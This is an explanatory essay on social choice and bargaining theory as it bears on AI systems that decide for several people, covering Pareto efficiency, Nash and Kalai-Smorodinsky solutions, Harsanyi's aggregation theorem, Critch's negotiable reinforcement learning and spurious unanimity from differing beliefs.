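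In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky found that Kaldor's test can approve both a move from one plan to another and the move back. Suppose plan X gives Ana two coffees and Ben one cake, while plan Y gives Ana one coffee and Ben two cakes. Each of them would rather have a coffee and a cake than two of either. The move from X to Y passes the test because Ben could then give Ana one of his cakes. She would have one of each, which she prefers to two coffees, and he would have one cake, as he did under X. The move from Y to X also passes, because Ana could then give Ben one of her coffees. He would have one of each, which he prefers to two cakes, and she would have one coffee, as she did under Y.

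This reversal is possible because the value of a cake depends on what else a person has. Scitovsky proposed requiring that a change pass the test and that the reverse change fail it. Under this stricter test, neither plan beats the other. The test can still rank three or more options inconsistently, because A may beat B and B may beat C without A beating C.

The more common complaint is that the test doesn't require anyone to pay. If Ana pays Ben, the move and the payment together are a Pareto improvement, and we don't need a weaker test to justify them. If she doesn't, Ben is 25 worse off, and it's hard to see why it should console him that she could have paid.

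Defenders of the test usually answer that governments can deal with unfairness through taxes and benefits, and that other decisions should make the total as large as possible. This is reasonable when taxes and benefits will in fact deal with the unfairness. An AI system that schedules operations or sets a chatbot's behavior generally can't tax anyone, so its designers would have to show that someone else will compensate the losers, or that the same people won't lose every time.

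### Bargaining over the gains

Bargaining theory offers a way to choose among efficient outcomes without adding up people's utilities. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution that depends on a *fallback*, which is what each person gets if they fail to agree. For each outcome that leaves nobody below the fallback, we multiply together everyone's gains over it. The solution is the outcome with the largest product.

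| Payoffs (Ana, Ben) | Product with fallback (0, 0) | Product with fallback (20, 60) |
|---|---|---|
| (100, 0) | 0 | Ben falls below |
| (80, 40) | **3,200** | Ben falls below |
| (45, 65) | 2,925 | 25 × 5 = 125 |
| (35, 75) | 2,625 | 15 × 15 = **225** |
| (0, 100) | 0 | Ana falls below |

If failure to agree leaves both with nothing, Nash's solution is (80, 40). If it leaves them at (20, 60), the solution is (35, 75), which is much better for Ben. Multiplying all of Ben's numbers by ten would multiply every product by ten and change neither choice, so the solution doesn't depend on how his scale compares with Ana's. But the dispute about baselines comes up again, because the solution depends on the fallback. Someone who can credibly threaten to make the other person's fallback worse can expect a better deal.

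Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different solution in 1975. They measured each person's gain as a fraction of the most that person could gain without pushing the other below the fallback, and chose the efficient outcome where these fractions are equal. Suppose again that Ana and Ben can share goods by time and that the fallback is (0, 0). Each could gain at most 100, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives them equal payoffs. Ana gets the camera, Ben gets the bicycle, and they split the laptop's time equally, for payoffs of (57.5, 57.5). Nash's solution gives Ana about 68% of the laptop's time, which yields about (66, 51).

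Kalai and Smorodinsky objected that Nash's solution can leave someone worse off when their options improve. Suppose the possible outcomes for Ana and Ben are (0, 100), (75, 75), (100, 0) and lotteries between them. With a fallback of (0, 0), Nash's solution and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution both pick (75, 75). Now add the outcome (100, 70). For any payoff Ana might get, Ben's highest possible payoff is at least as high as before, and usually higher. Yet Nash's solution moves to (100, 70), so Ben loses 5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to about (77, 77), so both gain.

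On the other hand, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can change when people lose an option that neither solution would have picked. If the donor of the goods decides that Ana may never use the bicycle, the most she can gain falls from 100 to 80. The solution then moves from (57.5, 57.5) to about (50, 63), although Ana wasn't going to get the bicycle anyway. Nash's solution doesn't change. Which of these oddities is worse depends on whether we think the most a person could gain should affect what they get. The Pareto criterion doesn't settle this, because both solutions are efficient.

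*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) examined what people think a good compromise is. Participants imagined a local health department choosing among three proposals that affected three equally large groups. In one example, a proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others, while another cut it by $51 for each group. The first has the larger sum of savings, $203 against $153, but the second has a much larger product. When the sum and the product favored different proposals, participants strongly preferred the one with the larger product.

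The result is some evidence that people don't simply add up benefits, but it doesn't show that they have Nash's solution in mind. In the example, a rule that favors the worst-off group, or one that only penalizes inequality, would also choose $51 for everyone. Moore and colleagues also gave every group the same fallback, so their experiment doesn't address how to account for different fallbacks, the question that matters most when people start from unequal positions.

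### Growth as a way out

If there is much more to go around, it may be possible to make everyone better off without settling who deserves what. In a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could make this possible by expanding resources enormously. He returned to the idea in a 2024 article with the same title.

Suppose Ana and Ben each own half of everything. If total resources grow by 50% and Ana takes 90% of the new total, Ben ends up with less than a third of what he had. If resources grow a thousandfold and she takes 90%, he still has 200 times as much as before.

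Drexler also argues that she would have little reason to take so much. He assumes that utility grows with the logarithm of resources, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. With thousandfold growth, half of the new total gives Ana a utility gain of 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000), and taking 90% raises this only to 7.5. If a failed grab would leave her where she started, it is worth trying only if its chance of success is above 92%. With 50% growth, a 41% chance would be enough. A failed grab could also start a war, which would raise the chance of success she needs.

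This is a good argument if people make one decision about the whole expansion, and Drexler says it depends on that. But growth may come in stages. If resources double ten times and people fight over the shares at each doubling, a grab is worth trying whenever its chance of success is above 54%. People may also be slow to believe in the expansion, so Drexler wants governments to work out plans beforehand.

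His goal is a future in which almost everyone is better off than now and almost no one is worse off. Without the "almost", one loser could block the whole plan. His baseline is the present, including its inequalities. In the talk, he describes ending poverty while preserving relative wealth, so that billionaires build starships and the poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. A more equal division of the same resources could also leave nearly everyone better off than today, so his goal doesn't settle which division to choose, though the choice would matter less for anyone's standard of living.

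A harder problem for the proposal is that some things people want don't grow with wealth. If Ana and Ben both want to be the richer of the two, a thousandfold expansion still leaves one of them disappointed. Drexler accepts that concern for status limits his argument, but thinks that high living standards for everyone would soften the problem. He says that the desire for power over others "remains problematic". He also thinks that countries could build defenses that keep them safe from richer rivals, but he asserts this without working it out. This matters because if Ana can use her 90% to dominate Ben, he may not be better off even with 200 times his old wealth.

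People also disagree about how others should live. Suppose Ana wants nobody to kill animals for food, and Ben likes steak. Greater wealth might resolve this by making lab-grown meat cheap and good enough for Ben. But if he insists on meat from a real cow, one of them has to lose, however rich they both become.

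## Must a system that avoids Pareto-inferior outcomes maximise a weighted sum of utilities?

Software that chooses for a group often gives each option a score and picks the option with the highest one. A common score is a *weighted sum*, which multiplies each person's utility by a fixed weight and adds the results. If Ana's weight is 2 and Ben's is 1, the division (80, 40) scores 200. A system that maximizes this sum never picks a Pareto-inferior outcome, as long as every weight is positive. Whether a system can avoid Pareto-inferior outcomes without maximizing a weighted sum depends on whether it can use lotteries and whether we judge its choices one by one or all together.

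### Positive weights guarantee efficiency

Suppose outcome x has the highest weighted sum of utilities and every weight is positive. If another available outcome y dominated x, moving from x to y would raise at least one term of the sum and lower none, so y would have a higher sum than x. But x has the highest sum, so no available outcome dominates it.

The argument fails if someone's weight is zero. Suppose Ana had no use for the bicycle, and a system gave all the weight to her. If she got the laptop and the camera, throwing the bicycle away would score as well as giving it to Ben. With some weights at zero, the maximum is guaranteed to pass only the weak form of the criterion, which requires that no alternative be strictly better for everyone.

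With Ana's and Ben's original values, the winning division depends on Ana's share of the total weight:

| Ana's share of the weight | Division with the highest sum |
|---|---|
| below 5/12 (about 42%) | (0, 100) |
| between 5/12 and 7/16 (about 44%) | (35, 75) |
| between 7/16 and 2/3 | (80, 40) |
| above 2/3 | (100, 0) |

Raising her share of the weight from 41% to 44% takes her from none of the three goods to two, so even a designer's casual choice of weights can greatly affect what she receives.

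### An efficient division that no weights select

The division (45, 65) is efficient, but it doesn't appear in the table. *Maximin*, the rule that makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, also selects this division, because the worse-off person gets 45 and would get at most 40 under any other.

No weights select (45, 65). Let w be Ana's share of the weight. (45, 65) gives Ana 10 more and Ben 10 less than (35, 75), so its weighted sum is at least as high only if w is at least 1/2. It gives Ana 35 less and Ben 25 more than (80, 40), so its weighted sum is at least as high only if 25(1 − w) ≥ 35w, which means that w is at most 5/12. No number satisfies both conditions.

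A system that chooses once from a fixed list doesn't have to maximize a weighted sum. It could use maximin, breaking ties in favor of the option that is better for the next-worst-off person, and so on, and it would always choose a Pareto-efficient option.

Lotteries change this. As we saw, one lottery between (80, 40) and (35, 75) is better for both people ex ante than (45, 65). On a graph, (45, 65) sits in a dent just below the straight line from (35, 75) to (80, 40), and the expected payoffs of lotteries between those two divisions are the points on that line. A set of payoffs is *convex* if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Allowing every lottery makes the set of expected payoffs convex, so it has no dents.

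In a convex set, every efficient point maximizes some weighted sum. If x is efficient, the points that are strictly better than x for everyone form a quadrant with its corner at x, and none of them is available. The quadrant and the available set are both convex and don't overlap, so a straight line through x separates them. (With three people the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a *hyperplane*.) The slope of the line gives the weights, and no available point has a higher weighted sum than x. None of the weights can be negative. If one were, raising that person's payoff far enough would move a point in the quadrant across the line, but the whole quadrant lies on one side of it.

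This proof allows zero weights, and sometimes they are unavoidable. Suppose the available payoffs to Ana and Ben, in that order, fill a quarter-circle with its curved edge running from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The point (1, 0) is efficient because every other point gives Ana less. But reducing Ana's payoff to 0.995 would allow Ben about 0.1. Near (1, 0), Ben can gain so much more than Ana loses that any positive weight on him, however small, moves the maximum of the weighted sum away from that point.

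*Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives an exact test of efficiency for convex sets. An outcome is efficient if and only if it remains after some series of rounds, each of which keeps only the remaining outcomes with the highest weighted sum. Early rounds may give some people zero weight, but the last must give everyone a positive weight. In the example with the useless bicycle, the first round maximizes Ana's payoff, and the second picks the version in which Ben gets the bicycle. Che and colleagues also show that one round with positive weights is enough when the set has flat sides rather than curved ones. This covers any system that chooses from a finite list of options and lotteries over them.

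Even then, the weights may not determine the choice. An even lottery between (80, 40) and (35, 75) has expected payoffs of (57.5, 57.5). If Ana's share of the weight is 7/16, this lottery has the same weighted sum as either division on its own and every other lottery between them, so maximising the sum gives the system no reason to prefer the equal result.

### The same weights for every choice

A system could still use one set of weights on Monday and another on Tuesday. The comments on *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about what this mathematics implies for AI, include an example of how this can go wrong.

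Suppose a system will face one of two choices, with equal probability. One is between (0, 4) and (1, 1), and the other is between (1, 1) and (4, 0), where each pair gives the utilities of two people. Maximin picks (1, 1) either way, so each person expects 1. A system that gives both people equal weight picks (0, 4) or (4, 0), so each person expects 2. Each of these outcomes is efficient among the options available in that choice, yet the maximin policy is worse for both people ex ante.

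Maximin does badly here because it trades one person's payoff against the other's at inconsistent rates. For a weighted sum to rank (1, 1) above (0, 4), Ana's weight must be at least three times Ben's, but to rank (1, 1) above (4, 0), Ben's weight must be at least three times Ana's.

We can treat a whole policy as a single option. If we know how likely each choice is to come up, and lotteries between policies are possible, then a policy that is efficient ex ante maximizes the expected weighted sum of utilities for some set of weights. That expected sum is the average of the weighted sums from the separate choices, so the policy must maximize the weighted sum in each choice that might come up, with the same weights throughout. A system that is efficient ex ante across all its choices therefore behaves as if it had fixed weights, whether or not anyone programmed them in.

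### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi reached a similar conclusion in 1955 from assumptions about how a planner should rank prospects. He made three:

1. Each person's preferences between prospects satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The planner's ranking of prospects satisfies them too.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is the planner.

Expected utility theory has four main axioms. A ranking must be complete and transitive. It must satisfy *independence*, so that if one prospect is better than another, mixing the same chance of a third prospect into both doesn't change which is better. It must also satisfy *continuity*, which excludes outcomes so good or so bad that no probability is small enough to offset them. A ranking that satisfies these axioms orders prospects by *expected utility*, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by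 their probabilities.

Harsanyi concluded that the planner must rank prospects by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs almost no mathematics. In outline, suppose Ana and Ben each receive a prize, and each person's utility is 0 for their worst prize and 1 for their best. Let V(a, b) be the planner's utility when Ana gets a prize worth a to her and Ben gets one worth b to him, with V(0, 0) = 0.

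Now compare two coin tosses. In the "together" toss, heads gives Ana a and Ben b, and tails gives them both 0. In the "apart" toss, heads gives Ana a and Ben 0, and tails gives Ana 0 and Ben b. Ana has an even chance of a in both tosses, and Ben has an even chance of b, so both people are indifferent. The planner must therefore be indifferent too:

½V(a, b) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, b)

Since V(0, 0) is 0, it follows that V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b).

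Ana is indifferent between a prize worth a and a gamble that gives her the best prize with probability a and the worst prize otherwise. If Ben gets his worst prize either way, he is indifferent too, so V(a, 0) = a × V(1, 0). Similarly, V(0, b) = b × V(0, 1). The planner's utility is therefore a weighted sum of a and b, with V(1, 0) as Ana's weight and V(0, 1) as Ben's.

The argument relies mostly on the comparison of the two tosses. If a and b are equal, the "together" toss always leaves Ana and Ben equally well off, while the "apart" toss always leaves one ahead. Someone who cares about equality of results may prefer the "together" toss, but the third assumption rules out this preference because Ana and Ben are each indifferent between the two tosses.

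Harsanyi's third assumption doesn't rule out negative weights. If the planner must also prefer any prospect that is better for someone and worse for no one, every weight in this proof is positive. The proof assumes that we can combine any prize for Ana with any prize for Ben. The theorem holds without that assumption, but several sets of weights may then fit the planner's ranking equally well. Agreement on the odds also matters, because people with different beliefs can favor the same plan for incompatible reasons.

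No real system will satisfy the third assumption perfectly, but Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, shows that if the violations are small, the system's ratings are still close to a weighted sum of utilities. Suppose a planner who follows expected utility theory rates options from 0 to 100, and whenever everyone finds one option at least as good as another, the planner rates the first at most 2 points below the second. Then some weighted sum of people's utilities, plus a constant, matches all the planner's ratings to within 1 point. In general, the gap is at most half the largest violation.

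### Does the theorem apply to AI?

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The forum post applies the theorem to a "Friendly AI", an AI built to serve everyone's preferences. It assumes that every person and the AI follow expected utility theory, that the AI prefers A to B whenever everyone does, and that there is at least one pair of options on which everyone agrees. It follows that the AI must maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities. Any other AI that follows expected utility theory could face a choice where it would pick an option that everyone thinks is worse.

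The post is aimed at readers who want an AI to give extra weight to equality. It argues that equality is good because people are averse to risk, which their utilities already reflect. Designers who add a separate term for equality risk building an AI that everyone wants to overrule.

One commenter answered that people who dislike a theorem's conclusion are free to look for the premise they reject. Several premises came under attack.

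The theorem assumes a fixed group of people with fixed preferences. An AI that served whoever was alive would give people a reason to create others who shared their values, and to kill those who didn't. The post's author accepted this and restricted the argument to a fixed population, which leaves open who that population should include.

Another objection concerns bargaining. Suppose one person wants the universe turned into paperclips and another wants it turned into staples. Without the AI they would fight, and each would have a 30% chance of winning. An AI that must leave neither of them worse off in expectation can't choose paperclips or staples outright. It has to prefer an even lottery to either certain outcome, but an expected utility maximizer can't strictly prefer a lottery to every one of its possible results. The proposed solution was for the two people to toss a coin to decide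 whether to build a paperclip AI or a staple AI. The critic replied that this works technically, but that the people themselves then make the fair choice, and neither AI represents their joint preferences.

Commenters also asked about a "parliament" in which delegates for different people or moral theories bargain over what to do. If the parliament always makes efficient choices, some weighted sum of utilities would select the same options. But one commenter thought it misleading to say that the parliament therefore "reduces" to adding up utilities, just as it would be misleading to say that any program that prints a whole number above 1 is multiplying primes. The theorem constrains only what a system chooses, so its designers can still decide how it chooses.

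The conclusion is also weaker than the post suggests. A system that gives one person all the weight satisfies the post's premises, so we can't use the theorem to distinguish a fair AI from one that serves a dictator.

### Choosing the weights

Arrow's theorem shows why designers can't easily avoid the problem of weights by using only people's rankings. Suppose a rule turns any combination of individual rankings of three or more options into a complete and transitive group ranking. Suppose it also satisfies unanimity and *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which means that the group's ranking of A against B depends only on how each person ranks A against B. Arrow proved that any such rule is a dictatorship, in which one person's strict preferences always prevail. The Borda count has no dictator, but it violates independence because a candidate's points depend on how many other candidates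 each voter ranks lower. So a rule that satisfies unanimity and has no dictator must use more information than separate rankings of each pair.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) uses an example from the economist Pearce to show that this information can matter. Four of five kindergarten children prefer x to y, and the fifth prefers y. Each of the four gets 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y, while the fifth child dies under x and is cured under y. The children's rankings show that a majority prefers x, but they don't include what each child gains or loses.

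Expected utilities measure how much each person prefers one option to another, relative to that person's other preferences. We still need a way to compare the strength of different people's preferences. Peitler and Schlag relax Arrow's restrictions slightly and require the planner to treat people alike. They prove that the planner must then scale each person's utilities so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1, and add them up. Depending on which restriction they relax, "worst" and "best" refer either to the options now available or to all options that could be available.

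This difference can determine whether a child dies. If we scale the children's utilities using only x and y, x wins by 4 to 1 and the fifth child dies. If we also count possible outcomes in which one of the other children dies, losing a toy barely lowers the other four children's utilities on their new scales, and y wins.

For Ana and Ben, both methods give equal weights when all eight divisions are available, because each person's payoffs run from 0 to 100. If no one may have both the laptop and the camera, Ana's payoffs run from 35 to 65 and Ben's from 25 to 75. Scaling to the available divisions gives Ana 5/8 of the weight and selects (45, 65). Scaling to all eight keeps the weights equal, so (45, 65) ties with (35, 75).

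The choice of scale can also change which policy is judged better. In another of Peitler and Schlag's examples, a monopolist can either charge students less than adults or charge everyone the same price. The single price raises consumers' total gain from $71,250 to $82,500. But on a scale from 0 to 1, the students' score falls from 0.25 to 0.06, while the adults' score rises only from 0.25 to 0.33. With equal numbers of students and adults, separate prices therefore score higher on the 0-to-1 scale.

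Even technical conventions involve a choice of weights. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a method for combining stakeholders' views on how to allocate donor hearts. Each stakeholder has a list of weights for different criteria, and the method scales each list so that the squares of its weights add up to 1, then averages the lists. If one stakeholder cares only about criterion A and another cares equally about A and B, A counts about 2.4 times as much as B in the average. A would count three times as much if each list were scaled so that the weights themselves added up to 1, which the paper mentions as an option.

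The forum discussion raised a different difficulty, altruism. Suppose Ana wants only her own happiness, while Ben wants the average of hers and his. If we add their utilities with equal weights, Ana's happiness counts three times as much as Ben's, so Ben is penalised for being generous. We could give Ben more weight or count only what each person wants for themselves, but the second remedy ignores some of what Ben prefers.

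*The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites Harsanyi's theorem in support of training a reward model to estimate the sum of users' utilities, and justifies equal weights by adding the assumption that society treats users alike. But that assumption doesn't determine how to put their utilities on a common scale. The paper also notes that its utilities concern outcomes that are certain, whereas the theorem concerns lotteries. Utilities estimated from choices between certain outcomes may not describe how users would choose between lotteries.

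### Does the sum measure welfare?

Harsanyi thought he had an argument for utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the numbers in his sum describe choices under risk and may not measure well-being.

Suppose a person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 and another with 0 have a total of about 3.2. Total well-being is 10 in both cases, but the equal division has the higher sum of utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept Sen's point and explain what remains of the theorem. If well-being is measurable and comparable, a planner who treats people impartially must have the same attitude to inequality as to risk. A planner who thinks it worth giving up some expected well-being to make one person's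 life safer must also give up some total well-being to help those who are worse off.

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether well-being had an exact numerical scale before anyone proposed one. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate her view with boxes in a warehouse. We can see that one box is bigger than another, but "twice as big" could mean twice the height or twice the volume. If "twice as well off" is just as vague, Harsanyi was proposing a way to make the idea of well-being precise, not confusing it with utility, and Greaves thinks the remaining disagreement is about words.

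Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer Sen differently. They start with a utilitarian ranking of riskless outcomes that doesn't depend on choices under risk, and show that an observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must use a weighted version of the same sum of utilities. This reply is stronger for anyone who believes such a ranking exists, although the weights may still be unequal. By contrast, *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) argues that at least one of Harsanyi's axioms is much stronger than it looks, because it forces two very different concepts of utility to coincide.

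Developers need to address this dispute if they say that their AI maximizes human welfare, but not if they only want it to respect unanimous preferences, since the theorem applies to preferences whatever they measure.

### Diamond's coin toss

Peter Diamond objected to applying the independence axiom to the planner. He thought that in a case like the concert ticket, tossing a coin is better than giving the ticket to either person outright. But if giving the ticket to Ana is exactly as good as giving it to Ben, independence implies that any lottery between the two is also exactly as good. This is sensible when one person is choosing between two equally good desserts, because that person has nobody else to be fair to.

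A defender of the sum can reply that it permits tossing, but only when tossing ties exactly with giving the ticket to either person. If Ben values the ticket at 1.1 and the weights are equal, giving it to him scores 1.1 and tossing scores 1.05, so the planner must give it to him, even though many people would still want to toss.

Another reply is to include the procedure in the outcome. "Ana gets the ticket after a fair toss" then differs from "Ana gets the ticket because the planner chose her", and people who care about the difference will have different utilities for the two. This defends the weighted sum if Ana and Ben care about the procedure. If neither does, and only the planner thinks the toss is fairer, the planner is adding a value that Ana and Ben don't share.

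Diamond's view also creates a problem after the toss. Suppose the coin favors Ana. The planner can now give her the ticket or toss again. If a toss is always better than handing the ticket over, the planner will never stop tossing. To avoid this, the planner has to remember that Ben has already had his chance, and keep to the original plan.

Instead of following Harsanyi's approach, a planner who can do that can choose the policy with the largest product of people's expected utilities. This rule favors the coin toss, even when Ben values the ticket at 1.1. In the earlier example with two possible choices, it favors the policy that picks (0, 4) or (4, 0), which gives each person an expected utility of 2. But if the choice between (0, 4) and (1, 1) then comes up and the planner recalculates, (1, 1) has the larger product. To get the benefit of the policy, the planner has to stick to it even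 when Ana would get nothing.

Because the policy is efficient, maximising a weighted sum with some set of fixed weights would lead to the same choices, apart from ties. For the ticket, Ana's weight would be 1.1 times Ben's, so giving it to Ana for certain ties with giving it to Ben for certain, and the planner is free to toss a coin. Someone who shares Diamond's concern can therefore accept the weighted sum as a description of an efficient planner's choices and still insist that the planner should set the weights and settle the ties on grounds of fairness.

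## What if people agree on a plan only because their beliefs differ?

A machine will divide a cake between Ana and Ben. Ana thinks there is a 90% chance of rain today, while Ben thinks there is only a 10% chance. The machine could cut the cake in half, or it could give the whole cake to Ana if it rains and to Ben if it doesn't. If each values cake in proportion to its size, they each expect 0.9 of the cake from the second plan, compared with 0.5 from an equal split. Both therefore prefer the second plan, although it will leave one of them with nothing.

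The equal split is Pareto-inferior to the bet ex ante, but the bet doesn't create any cake. Ana and Ben together expect 1.8 cakes from a machine that has only one, so at least one of their forecasts must be wrong.

The argument that an efficient system behaves as if it had fixed weights holds only if everyone agrees on the odds. When people disagree about the odds, it is also less clear that a system should choose whatever everyone prefers.

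### A machine with two owners

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) worked out what a Pareto efficient machine would do for two owners who disagree about facts as well as goals. The owners might be a couple with a household robot, or two countries that deploy a powerful AI system together.

A *policy* specifies what the machine will do after each thing it might observe. Ana judges a policy by her expected utility, calculated with her own beliefs, and Ben does the same with his. As before, if the machine can choose between policies at random, every efficient policy maximizes the weighted sum

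w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

for some starting weights w₁ and w₂. Here E₁[U₁] is Ana's utility as she expects it, and E₂[U₂] is Ben's as he expects it. Each expectation is an average over the possible observations, weighted by how likely that person thinks they are. The whole sum therefore splits into one piece for each observation o:

w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o]

P₁(o) is the probability Ana assigned to o beforehand, and E₁[U₁ | o] is the utility she expects once the machine has observed o. The machine's actions after rain affect only the piece for rain, so it should then make that piece as large as possible. In doing so, it gives Ana the weight w₁P₁(o) and Ben the weight w₂P₂(o). In a longer series of decisions, P₁(o) is the probability Ana assigned to everything the machine has observed so far, given its actions.

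If Ana and Ben start with equal weights, rain changes the ratio of Ana's weight to Ben's to 9 to 1, and the machine gives Ana the cake. Dry weather changes the ratio to 1 to 9, and Ben gets the cake. The same bet results whenever Ana's starting share of the weight is between 10% and 90%. Suppose the machine keeps making decisions, and Ana and Ben each repeat their own forecast every day and treat the days as independent. After a rainy first day, a second day of rain would raise the ratio to 81 to 1, and a dry second day would make the weights equal again.

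The formula is the same as Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence. The machine acts as if a hidden coin flip had made either Ana's or Ben's beliefs true, and only that person's wishes counted. It then tries to infer how the coin fell. Critch treats this coin as a fiction, since being right about the weather doesn't make anyone's wishes more important. The weights shift because both owners would agree beforehand to let them.

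When the owners have the same beliefs, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are always equal, so the ratio of the weights never changes. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a version of the same work, points out that Harsanyi's fixed weights are this special case.

In Critch's example, fixed weights do worse than the bet. A whole cake is worth 30 to either person and half a cake is worth 20, and the two disagree about whether the cake will look red or green to the machine's sensors. Ana is 90% sure of red and Ben is 90% sure of green. Giving Ana the cake if it looks red and Ben the cake if it looks green is worth 27 to each in expectation, against 20 for an equal split. Whatever the cake's color, a machine with fixed weights gives Ben everything if Ana's share of the weight is below a third, gives Ana everything if it is above two thirds, and splits the cake in between. At the two boundaries, one person still expects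 at most 20 however the machine breaks ties.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small version of such a machine in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. It moved around a grid representing a frozen lake. One owner wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed it had a 20% chance of slipping to a neighboring square on each move.

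In a world without slipping, the machine first headed for goal 2. Each successful move multiplied the first owner's relative weight by 1/0.8, or 1.25, so eight in a row multiplied it by about six. The machine then turned and went to goal 1. In a slippery world, the machine slipped on its first move. The first owner's weight dropped to zero because that owner had thought slipping impossible, and the machine went to goal 2.

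The test confirms that a program can carry out the policy, though only on a toy problem. It also shows a danger in the formula, which permanently removes all influence from anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens, however much they have at stake.

### Averaging beliefs and values separately

A more familiar approach is to average people's forecasts, add up their utilities, and choose the plan with the highest expected total. In Critch's example, splitting the cake has a total utility of 40 and the bet has 30, whatever color the cake looks. A planner who weights the two people equally would therefore split the cake under any forecast, although both people prefer the bet.

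No other way of averaging would solve the general problem. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, considered procedures that form the group's beliefs only from individual beliefs and its values only from individual values. They proved that if the group must accept any belief that everyone shares and always make a Pareto-efficient choice, its beliefs must be those of one person.

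Philippe Mongin extended the problem in 1995 to planners who don't necessarily combine beliefs and values in separate steps. He summarizes the result in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015). Suppose the planner and all the individuals maximize expected utility, each with one set of beliefs and one set of values. If people's beliefs and values differ enough, a planner who respects the weak form of unanimity must copy either one person's beliefs or one person's values, and no planner can satisfy the strong form.

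Critch's machine avoids this result because it uses two forecasts, one for each owner, and its preference about who gets the cake depends on the weather.

Perhaps the trouble comes from demanding exact probabilities. If Ana thinks the chance of rain is somewhere from 40% to 60%, and Ben thinks it is from 55% to 75%, a planner could work with the range they share. Earlier work had shown that such an overlap is enough for the planner to respect unanimity and still give everyone some weight, provided that the planner may leave some options unranked. But Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that overlap is not enough when people find some probabilities more plausible than others. There must be a forecast that everyone finds *most* plausible. If 50% is the most plausible figure for Ana and 51% is for Ben, the planner has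 to ignore one of them completely. (The proof assumes that each person cares about some difference between outcomes that leaves everyone else indifferent.)

So a planner with a single view of the world can't both respect every unanimous preference and take everyone's interests into account, even when people nearly agree. Critch keeps unanimity and gives up the single view. Many economists and philosophers would rather weaken the unanimity requirement.

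### Spurious unanimity

Mongin's case for weakening the Pareto principle begins with an example. An international organization will pay for a bridge between a poor country with a traditional way of life and its fast-growing neighbor if the people of the poor country agree. Some of them expect the bridge to bring in so many goods and visitors that the old way of life will disappear, and they are glad. The others want to keep the old way of life, and they expect the bridge to add a little convenience without threatening it. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin thinks this agreement gives the organization no reason to build it.

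The argument is that someone who chooses for others needs a reason to rank one option above another, and that people's preference for an option is not in itself such a reason. The chooser must therefore look at why they prefer it. In this case, their reasons conflict, and the unanimity principle provides no way to decide which to accept. Mongin calls such agreement *spurious unanimity*. The bridge may still be a good idea, but the organization would have to decide which group is right.

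Someone who thinks people's preferences should count simply because people hold them will reject the second step. Mongin replies that a preference may be no more than a taste, or may overlook important consequences. This reply is more convincing when the choice is about a bridge than when it is about a cake.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give another example, in which two gentlemen can fight a duel or call it off. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each is 85% sure that he will win, so his expected utility from fighting is 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1. Both therefore prefer to fight, but their total utility will be −4 whoever wins. If they agreed on the odds, at least one would back out, because each prefers to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five sixths, and they can't both have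 that chance.

They propose applying unanimity only to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, society must be too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when society's utilities are a weighted sum of individual utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of individual probabilities. As with Harsanyi's theorem, ensuring that every weight is positive requires a further condition. With equal positive weights, the planner prefers that the duel not take place, and splits the cake in Critch's example. On this view, splitting the cake is correct, whereas Critch regards it as a failure of fixed weights.

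Similar agreements can arise in politics. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment both favor requiring a two-thirds majority, because each side believes that more than two thirds of voters agree with it. A designer who asked these people to choose a voting rule for an AI system could easily mistake their agreement for a shared view of what is fair.

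People with the same beliefs can also agree for conflicting reasons if those beliefs are imprecise. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) imagine two politicians comparing a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. The reform is worth 30 to the first and −70 to the second in one state of the world, and the reverse in the other. Both politicians think the first state's probability could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. At 80%, the first politician expects to gain 10 from the reform, and at 20%, so does the second. So neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform. Society can still say so, because the two payoffs add up to −40 in both states, and a planner who gives the politicians equal weight must therefore prefer the status quo under every forecast.

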